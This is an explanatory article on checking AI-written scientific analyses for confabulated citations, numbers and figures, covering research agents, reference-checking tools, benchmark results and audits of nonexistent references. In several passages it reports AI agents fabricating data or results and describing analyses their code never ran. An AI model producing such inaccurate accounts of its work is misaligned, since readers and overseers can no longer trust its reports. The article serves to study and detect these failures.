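# Checking AI-written scientific analyses for confabulated citations, numbers and figures

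## What an AI-written analysis consists of and where it can go wrong

An AI-written scientific analysis is a paper or report that a software agent, running on a large language model, both researched and wrote. It can look finished even when parts of it are not based on anything the agent read or ran. It may cite a publication that doesn't exist, report a number that no experiment produced, or include a figure that doesn't show what its caption describes. To find these errors, a checker compares the paper with library databases, the full text of the cited works, and the agent's artifacts, which are the code, data, logs and result files it left behind.

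*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some agents only propose ideas, while others continue through to a manuscript. The best known of the latter is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system proposes ideas, drops those too close to papers it finds on the search service Semantic Scholar, writes and runs experiment code, and keeps notes after each run, like a lab journal. It then uses its notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and searches for works to cite in 20 rounds. The team submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the average threshold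 for acceptance.

FARS, a system from the company Analemma, works at a larger scale. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a 417-hour run that produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. Every paper went through ideation, planning, experiment and writing in a shared workspace. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and an objective that a scientist supplies, and runs for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a notebook, a file that holds code together with its output.

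### From data to sentence

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to extend existing papers. In its inner loop, a coding agent writes a script and the surrounding program runs it, then they do the same for a plotting script. If a result file appears, the program labels the code "Non-Buggy". If an image also appears, the program gives the plot a similar label. These labels show little more than that the files exist. A script that loads the wrong dataset or averages the wrong column would get them too.

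An AI-written analysis is produced in a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Running code on the data produces a result file, a number or figure is taken from that file, and a sentence in the paper reports it. The sentence may also cite someone else's work, which went through its own series of steps. The provenance of a reported item is the recorded path back to the data, code and run that produced it.

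The data may be false from the start. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests the academic integrity of AI systems, includes a genomics task in which an agent might add invented records to the results, and an interview-coding task in which it might save a placeholder file and present it as the response of a real outside service. The benchmark counts both as fabrication. The code may implement a different method from the one in the paper. An audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) found a paper that described a scheduling system with a compact bitwise encoding and a substitute for its simulator that needed less computation, but the submitted code used ordinary Python sets and called the full simulator at every step. The run may crash, stop early or use settings other than those stated. The agent may also copy a value from the wrong row of the result file into the text.

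Figures need some care because one paper can contain both figures made from data and figures made from text. FARS draws its analytical plots by running scripts over saved outputs, but it uses an image generator to make its method diagrams from a written description.

The prose is the least reliable part of an AI-written analysis. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in September 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model presented accurate tables from an experiment's result files alongside three unsupported claims about how the paper and its code fitted together. The model stated both in the same tone and with the same confidence. A single observation can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why a correct table is not a reason to trust the paragraph beneath it.

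Errors early in an analysis do the most damage, because every later step can be carried out faithfully and still pass them on. If a script trains and tests a model on the same examples, the result file, the figure and the text will all accurately report an inflated score. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors are amplified in this way when systems do not preserve provenance.

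Volunteer reviewers of the FARS papers had access to code, logs and raw outputs, so their 282 reviews give some idea of which problems are common. Hallucinated methods or baselines came up in 22 reviews, fabricated results in 21, hallucinated citations in 16 and contradictions within the paper in 37. The most common problem, found in 64 reviews, was faulty experimental design, such as making an unfair comparison or leaving out an unfavourable run. A language model sorted the reviews into these categories, so the counts are approximate.

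### A sentence to test

The following sentence is a constructed example, and the later sections test it piece by piece.

> "Over three seeds the encoder's mean relative error was 0.045 (Figure 3), below the 0.061 reported in [12]."

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so "three seeds" means three separate training runs. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true value. The sentence is short and ordinary, and it raises at least five questions:

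- Does the work listed as number 12 exist?
- Does that work give 0.061, and for the same quantity?
- Is 0.045 the mean relative error over those three runs?
- Does the code train the encoder that the paper describes?
- Does Figure 3 plot those runs?

The evidence for each answer is in a different place. A library database can show whether the cited work exists, but somebody has to open the work to find the 0.061. The 0.045 may well be in a result file and still be the wrong number, such as the error of the best seed, the median, or the error on the data used for tuning. Saying "below" is a further claim, which holds only if both numbers measure the same thing on comparable data.

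A checker needs the artifacts to answer the last three questions, and they are often missing. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces that others would need to reproduce a run.

### Why language models confabulate

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, without consulting a record. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open-source model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

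The same researchers published a fuller explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two stages in making a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the text. A birthday that appears only once follows no pattern, so the model can only learn it as an isolated fact. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the training text contains no errors.

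The proof goes through an easier task, which is telling valid texts from false ones. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible false ones. Turn the model into a classifier that accepts a text whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this classifier on an even mix of valid and false texts. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the model's rate of generating false texts, err_IIV is the classifier's error rate ("IIV" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted texts departs from the true one. Half of the reasoning is easy to see. A false text that the classifier wrongly accepts has, by the rule just given, more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so the model will sometimes write it. Where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do with 364 wrong birthdays for each correct one,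 the subtracted terms are small, and a model that cannot separate true from false must produce falsehoods.

Later training, the second stage, reduces such errors. But most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

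None of this is specifically about research agents, but it extends to them easily. The mean error of last night's run isn't in any training text. An agent can get it right by reading the result file, but if the file is missing, the agent can still easily write a plausible number. The theory fits invented numbers and references better than it fits a value copied from the wrong run, because in that case the model had a record and took the wrong line from it.

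Fluent text has no link to the research record unless someone creates one. FARS has a separate agent link each central claim to its experiments and source files before drafting starts, but reviewers still found fabricated results in some of its papers.

### Words for what goes wrong

From here on, "confabulation" means a statement that a model produces because it is plausible rather than because a source, run or record supports it. The word implies nothing about intent. "Hallucination" is used more often, but Kalai and colleagues, who use it, note that the phenomenon has little in common with human perceptual experience.

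Comparing an analysis with the record can reveal fabrication or misattribution. Fabrication means reporting a source, value or experiment that never existed. Misattribution means reporting a real value as the result of a different experiment, metric, run or statistic from the one that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two papers that both report an accuracy figure. In one, nobody computed the figure, and in the other, the agent computed it under a different seed, data split or model. Searching the agent's files for the number may expose the first error but will probably miss the second. Usage varies, and the rules of *SciIntegrity-Bench* also count it as fabrication when an agent calls one language model and reports using another.

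An honest error is a mistake in work that was actually done and that the paper describes truthfully, such as a poor choice of statistical test. Misconduct is a judgement about responsibility, so it requires evidence of what someone knew or neglected, and a mismatch between two files is not enough by itself. Often comparing the files is inconclusive because a log is missing or a label is ambiguous, and the claim is then unverifiable but not shown to be false.

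### The 2025 test of The AI Scientist

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) provided early evidence of these errors. In this independent trial, the AI Scientist used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small film-rating dataset to research energy-efficient recommender systems. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, at a cost of about $6 each, and four of those manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. That count does not separate invented values from misreported ones.

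One of the experiments went wrong without an invented number. It tested a model on fewer slices of the data than the standard method uses, to save energy. The system's plan was to try two, three, four and five slices, but its code only used two, and it never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because by design it can save energy but cannot improve accuracy.

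Systems have become far more capable since, so the Siegen failure rates are a poor guide to current ones. Miyai and colleagues noted in 2025 that the findings concerned an early system. Tang and colleagues ran one automated reviewer over the public output of several systems. It gave 71 papers by The AI Scientist an average of 2.29 out of 10 and 165 FARS papers an average of 5.00. The comparison is rough, as the systems worked on different topics, and human reviewers gave the FARS papers only 3.23. Confabulation persists despite the better scores. Reviewers recorded integrity problems in 39 of 140 FARS papers, and 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems.

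### How to read a checker's score

Precision and recall measure how well a checker works. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of target cases that it finds. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common target cases are among the items it checks.

Suppose a checker looks for false claims, and 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a base rate of 5%. It flags 40 of the 50, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims by mistake, so only 40 of its 135 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker with the same error rates would flag 400 false claims and 50 true ones, and its precision would be 89%. Precision measured on papers with many false claims therefore overstates how precise the checker will be on papers with few.

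Some checkers work in the opposite direction and certify claims as sound. For these, high precision means that few certified claims are bad, and low recall means that many sound claims are not certified.

Many checks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that assesses material against a rubric and returns a verdict. LLM judges can assess things that no fixed rule covers, but research reviewed by Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the order of the candidates affects their verdicts and that they tend to prefer their own output. A judge can also miss errors that are not visible in the material it inspects. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent's report described a robustness check that catalogued 30 passages in one historical text and 14 in another. The code the agent had run contained no such catalogue, only about twenty scores the agent had assigned by hand.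 The LLM judge never compared the report with the code, and it gave the report full marks on every dimension.

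## Checking that a cited work exists

The test sentence credits an error of 0.061 to reference 12. Before looking for the 0.061, a checker has to confirm that the work exists. An existence check compares the reference with public records to see whether a real publication has the same title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and identifiers. Any reader can run it, because it needs nothing from the agent's own files. As the librarian Tay points out, verifying a citation shows that the paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

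GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 references that the company's staff confirmed as fabricated. One of them looks ordinary. It names seven authors, from T. Qiao to Y. Yang, and gives the title "Clip-score: A robust scoring metric for text-to-image generation", the year 2022 and a number on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers ahead of journal publication.

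### From a reference list to a verdict

The checker first has to extract the references from the document. This is easy if they come in a BibTeX file, which stores each reference as text with labelled fields. A PDF is harder, because the software must find the reference list, separate its entries and rejoin any that run over a column or page. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer that does this in two passes. One model locates and transcribes each entry, then another uses the transcription and a picture of the entry to split it into fields. When Li and colleagues used fixed rules for the splitting, only 85.6% of author fields were correct, compared with 98.2% when a language model reread the text. A single misread digit in an arXiv number can make a good reference point to the wrong paper.

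CiteTracer then looks up the reference, starting with its own store of known references, which takes the fewest resources to search. It then follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly indexes at once, and finally runs a general web search. It stops as soon as the evidence shows that the reference is real, so it may need only one query to confirm a genuine reference to a well-known paper but goes through every stage for a fabricated one.

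The Clip-score reference shows why a checker needs to confirm that the paper it finds is the one cited. The reference's arXiv number works but leads to another paper, and a title search finds a real article with a loosely similar title. A checker that stopped at either result would pass the reference.

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, therefore treat whatever the lookup returns as a candidate, which their tool then compares with the reference. It measures how similar the two titles are with this formula:

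sim(a, b) = max(0, 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)) × 100

Here lev(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn title a into title b, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the titles. Typing "Deep leaning" for "Deep learning" is one edit in 13 characters, so the similarity is 92. If an identifier leads to a real paper but its title has little in common with the cited title, as with Clip-score, CiteCheck has a second language model recheck the citation.

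The checker should also compare the other fields, after removing differences that don't matter, such as capitalization, punctuation and standard abbreviations of conference names. CiteTracer marks each field as matching, missing or mismatched. If every field in the reference matches a single record, it accepts the reference without using a language model. Rules of this kind settled 61.7% of the references in its BibTeX test.

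A checker should tolerate some differences in year and venue, since the same paper can have several legitimate versions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found that 112 of the 250 quantum computing papers they sampled had both a journal version and an arXiv version, each with its own correct details. A checker that has only the journal version's details will find a mismatch in a correct citation to the arXiv version.

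Any citation that is still unclear goes to a model or a person. CiteTracer has three language-model judges, which specialise in acceptable variations, ambiguous cases and likely fabrications. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a single general judge, the F1 score on ambiguous cases, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 95.8 to 20.8. Both versions had the same evidence, so the drop came entirely from how they assessed it.

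Clip-score is easy to judge because no record has its title, its author list doesn't clearly match any other paper's, and its arXiv number belongs to a different paper. A person can confirm this in a few minutes by opening the arXiv page and searching for the exact title.

### Grading the verdict

Many checkers answer only "real" or "fake". That is too crude to act on. An invented paper and a real paper with the wrong page numbers both fail a strict match, but an author should delete one and correct the other. CiteTracer instead assigns each reference one of 12 codes in three classes:

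| Class | Codes |
|---|---|
| Real | R1 exact match; R2 difference in formatting only; R3 author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1 variant of an author's name, such as Kate for Katherine; P2 non-academic source, such as a blog post; P3 minor detail that no index records |
| Hallucinated | H1 wrong title; H2 wrong authors; H3 wrong venue; H4 wrong year; H5 wrong identifier; H6 minor detail that an index contradicts |

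A doubtful volume number gets the code H6 if an index gives a different volume, and P3 if no index gives a volume, because then nothing contradicts the reference.

CiteCheck sorts citations into three classes by severity. An exact citation describes a real work correctly, a minor hallucination points to a real work but gets some details wrong, and a major hallucination matches no real work. A language model scores how well a reference matches a candidate work on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.25 and above count as exact, scores below 1.25 as major hallucinations, and scores in between as minor ones. Khajavi and colleagues chose these cut-offs using 190 references kept out of the test set.

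Tools use these labels differently. CiteCheck classifies a real paper cited with the wrong year as a minor hallucination, CiteTracer classifies it simply as "hallucinated", and GPTZero leaves out errors that a person could plausibly have made. Anyone comparing two tools' accuracy figures should first check what each tool counts as an error.

How a tool combines the fields matters as much as the labels. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, examined a free checker on the website AtomGPT, which looks for the closest papers on Semantic Scholar and gives each a score:

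S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

Each part is scored from 0 to 100, and the tool uses the scores of the best-scoring paper. It reports "verified" at 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. Neralla and colleagues tested it on GPTZero's 100 fabricated references. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified".

The formula explains much of this. A fabricated reference that copies a real title exactly but gets every author wrong scores 60 points for the title and at most 15 for the venue, so the result is always "partial". GPTZero's list includes such a case, a paper on the web agent Webvoyager credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". When the tool can't extract an author list or a venue, it uses the title score in its place. A reference with a copied title, one in three surnames correct and no venue then scores 60 + 8.3 +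 15 = 83.3, which counts as verified. Two of the six misses had exactly this score.

Author names were by far the best evidence. The average author score was 3.5 for references the tool called likely hallucinated and 60.4 for the six it verified. Titles were a poor guide, with an average score of 93.6 even in the partial group. The tool therefore weights authors and titles the wrong way round, as Neralla and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that their test contained no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

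### What the developers' own tests show

CiteTracer reportedly scored 97.1% on each of two test sets, but the two scores measure different things. The first set has 2,450 references, which Li and colleagues made from real ones by leaving some correct and having a language model alter particular fields in the rest. CiteTracer gave 97.1% of these the right code when it read them from BibTeX. The second set has 957 fabricated references from papers that conference chairs had rejected because of them. CiteTracer labelled 929 of these (97.1%) as "hallucinated" and the other 28 as "potential".

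False alarms can be measured only on the first set, because the second contains no genuine references. CiteTracer wrongly labelled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated (3.3%) when it read them from BibTeX, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it read them from PDFs. It missed almost no altered references in either format, accepting only 2 of more than 1,100 as real.

Khajavi and colleagues evaluated CiteCheck with 982 physics references, of which 356 were correct, 300 had altered details and 326 described invented papers. It correctly classified 88.9% of the 792 references held back for testing, compared with 83.2% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples. CiteCheck's F1 score was 98.3 for invented papers but only 81.7 for minor errors, which are harder to classify because a small difference may be a mistake or just another acceptable way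 to cite the work. This result should reassure anyone whose main worry is papers that don't exist, but it comes from a single field, and one language model produced all the errors in the references.

How much do such artificial errors resemble real ones? Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, offer the best material for an answer, because they tested the same tools on a generated set and on references they collected from actual manuscripts. They conclude that the two sets agree well. Part of their evidence is that GPTZero caught 72% of the fabricated references in both. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, and there the results are very different:

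| Checker | Genuine references wrongly flagged, generated set | Genuine references wrongly flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. The genuine references in the generated set were clean database records, whereas those in manuscripts have abbreviations, gaps and odd formatting. That probably explains some of the change, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. A low false-alarm rate on clean references is weak evidence of a low rate on messy ones. CiteAudit's own system did best on the real-world set, where 14% of the references were fake, with 75% precision and 95% recall.

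GPTZero reports that it catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations. Shi and colleagues report a much lower figure, 72%, and Li and colleagues got 67% on their own altered references. GPTZero's narrower definition of a flawed citation may explain part of the gap, since both groups' tests include errors such as a wrong year.

### HALLMARK and the choice of a verifier

When developers test their own tools on their own data, their results can't be compared. To make results comparable, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, ran 13 verifiers on the same references under the same rules, then added several that combine a model with database lookups. Their benchmark has 2,526 BibTeX entries, 1,036 of them valid, and covers 14 types of error. These range from obvious errors, such as placeholder authors, to ones that are hard to find, such as a title that differs from a real one by a word or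 two.

The table below shows results for some of the verifiers on the benchmark's development portion. The last column shows their calculated precision for a collection in which 2% of references are bad, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Verifier | Bad references caught | Valid references wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
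| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

The share of bad references a verifier catches is a poor measure of its usefulness. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 both catch 91%, but DeepSeek also flags most valid references. Small models are even worse. Several open models flagged more than 95% of all references, valid or not, so their verdicts carried almost no information.

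In this test, giving models access to databases raised recall but did not improve precision. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, but genuine papers are often missing from one database or another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, lookups more than tripled the rate of false alarms. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several sources lack it or when a record contradicts it, and sending the rest to a person.

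The two-stage arrangement in the last row does roughly that. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, checks every reference and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This arrangement has the best results in the table, but Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and warn that its scores are an upper bound. The design looks sound, but it is not yet clear whether it would do as well with someone else's program in the first stage, or on errors its makers hadn't thought of.

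The age of a reference also affects how often models wrongly flag it. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references in the main set, mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of valid ones from 2024 and 2025. It seems to have treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, stayed at 7% and 12%. They may be less prone to treating unfamiliar papers as fake, or their training data may have included those papers. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

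Even these false-alarm rates aren't stable. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026 on the same references. Rewording the prompt moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but changed the ranking of the models much less. So HALLMARK is more useful for choosing a verifier than for predicting how many false alarms it will raise. To estimate that number, users can run the verifier on references they already know to be genuine.

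The choice also depends on the job. A researcher checking 40 references in an agent's draft can tolerate some false alarms and should want high recall, but a conference checking hundreds of thousands needs a low false-alarm rate because someone has to review each flag. Which tool ranks first depends on how hallucination is defined. If flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false alarm, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage version.

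### Where the errors come from

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) report a smaller test that is closer to ordinary use. At GESIS, a German social science institute, they checked by hand all 104 references in three scholarly documents and found problems with 33, from wrong titles to untraceable works. They then tried five freely available tools.

| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that are right |
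|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Almost a third of the references in the sample had problems, but no more than half of any tool's flags were correct. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, which is no better than flagging at random. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers. The high number of false alarms is harder to dismiss because it affected all five tools.

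Badalova and Mayr trace many of the errors to extraction. If the software cuts a title short or joins two entries, it searches for a work that nobody cited. Some tools expect a particular layout or need extra components that users must set up correctly.

Another cause is that no index covers everything. Books, theses, reports and non-English works are more likely to be missing than English-language journal articles, and new papers take time to appear. When Rao and Callison-Burch drew their sample in March 2026, most of that year's AI conference proceedings weren't in OpenAlex, a large open index. Lookups can also fail for papers in established journals. The lookup service they used returned valid records for 96.7% of the quantum computing versions they requested but only 49.4% of the medical ones, largely because of paywalls. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education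 research, found no title match on Semantic Scholar for 239 of 904 references. The auditors searched further for these and dropped every reference for which they found a credible record.

An index may itself have the wrong year or omit an author, which makes a correct reference look mistaken. DBLP, a computer science index, adds numbers to some names to tell people apart, so a naive comparison would treat "Ting Chen" and "Ting Chen 0007" as different authors. Li and colleagues note that search engines can also pick up a fabricated reference once it is in circulation, and a checker that relies on web search might then accept it as real. Kim and colleagues had to relabel 27 papers in one part of the HALLMARK benchmark when an audit found that they were real after all.

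The same tool can give different results for the same reference. The AtomGPT checker uses a language model to split references into fields, and the split can vary from run to run. The checker also relies on Semantic Scholar, and if that service is busy and returns nothing, the reference scores zero, just as an invented one might. Running the check again is a sensible first response to a surprising flag.

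### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a collection has 100,000 references, of which 200 are fabricated. That is 0.2%, close to the 2025 estimates for several paper archives by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. A checker that catches 97% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones, roughly CiteTracer's performance on BibTeX, would produce:

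- 0.97 × 200 = 194 correct flags
- 0.03 × 99,800 = 2,994 false alarms

Only 194 of the 3,188 flags (about 6%) are correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 266 hours. Even perfect recall would add only six correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3% to about 0.2%.

A second check on the flagged references should use different evidence, such as a library catalogue or the publisher's own site. If a second checking tool had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on those references would leave about 188 correct flags and 90 false alarms, raising precision to 68%. The real gain would be smaller, because the tools mostly query the same indexes and a thesis that one can't find will probably be missing for the other.

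The calculation is much more favorable for text written by agents if bad references are more common there. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, give some idea of how common they are. A deep research agent searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. Rao and colleagues collected the web addresses cited by two such agents and by eight models that do a simpler search. They tried to open each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

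By this test, 10.7% of the deep research agents' addresses were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average for the simpler systems, so the results don't show that deep research itself leads to more hallucinated addresses. Both agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

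A cited work may also exist even if its address is bad. The agent may have mangled the link to a real paper, and the archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed. Even when the address works, the authors and title beside it may be wrong. Still, these rates suggest that an agent's draft may contain far more bad references than a typical journal. If 10% of references were fabricated, about 78% of the flags from the checker with the 97% and 3% rates would be correct.

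### Using a flag

At these error rates, a flag is only a reason to look at the reference. If a checker has a 3% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a paper with 40 genuine references has about a 70% chance of getting at least one flag. Rejecting every paper with a flag would therefore mean rejecting many honest ones.

The person who follows up should first compare the printed reference with what the software extracted, because the only problem may be that the software split the reference incorrectly. Next they can open the identifier, search for the exact title, and check the authors' publication lists or the contents page of the journal volume. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of a bad reference than a failed search. If the journal's contents page shows another article on the cited pages, or the arXiv number leads to a different paper and the title can't be found, the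 reference is bad. If a search for an obscure thesis finds nothing, the reference is unverifiable, and the author should be able to supply a copy.

An incorrect reference can still be meant for a real work. GPTZero listed a reference to a paper called "Mineclip", whose title and authors it couldn't match to anything. The citing paper's authors replied that they had made an error generating the entry, and named the work they had meant, a real paper with a different title and the same first author. The published reference was still wrong, but the remedy was to correct it.

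Such errors are common even when the model knows which paper to cite. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for BibTeX entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, and the models did much worse on recent papers than on famous ones. The share rose to 78.3% when the models revised their entries against records that a program had fetched from publishers and indexes. An agent that copies its references from such records will give the checker far fewer mismatches.

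Agents can also check their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works, and the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had just flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

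## How many nonexistent references reach papers, and what publishers do

An existence check can test one reference list, but counting unmatched references across the whole literature wouldn't show how many are invented, because most would be false alarms. Some references failed to match long before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore use that earlier failure rate as a baseline and count only the excess. If 0.6% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.0% fail today, they would estimate that 0.4% are invented, although nobody can tell which of the unmatched references those are.

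### The audit of 111 million references

The audit covers 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. A program searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of references unmatched. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search on Google Scholar accounted for some of the rest. The remaining unmatched rate stayed fairly level through late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

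| Archive | What it holds | References checked, 2020–2025 | Excess unmatched rate | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

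PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the monthly total because of its size. Zhao and colleagues checked only a 10% sample of its papers, so its count is evidently scaled up. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming that the trends in all four archives continued to December.

They call this figure conservative, and in some ways it is. The check looks only at titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts any title that several papers cite on Google Scholar, so it misses invented titles that have spread. But the figure could also be too high, because the method assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed as common as before. If authors now cite more sources that the indexes lack, the excess includes those too. The best evidence that language models are the main cause is that the excess is larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts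 show more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44) and in individual papers that show those signs.

Social science and computer science have the highest rates of nonexistent references. Within a field, these references are spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references don't match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half don't match rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern fits authors accepting a few bad chatbot suggestions better than a small group producing wholly fake papers.

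Comparing authors is harder when nobody knows which references are invented. Zhao and colleagues give each unmatched reference from period t a probability p_t of being hallucinated and a probability q_t = 1 − p_t of being an ordinary failure. They then fit

y_i = α + γ_category + δ_t + βp_t + θq_t + ε_i

where y_i is some property of the citing paper, such as how many papers its last author had published by 2022. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between fields and periods, and ε is random error. The coefficient β estimates how far papers with hallucinated references differ from similar papers without them. On arXiv, their last authors had 62% fewer earlier publications, and in PubMed Central 27% fewer. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates. By 2025 the gap in output had closed, so the authors most likely to cite nonexistent work were publishing about as much as their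 peers.

### What moderation and peer review removed

Volunteer moderators screen arXiv submissions with some help from software, but they don't audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references were in accepted manuscripts, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

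Journals did little better at catching hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Rates of hallucinated references were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

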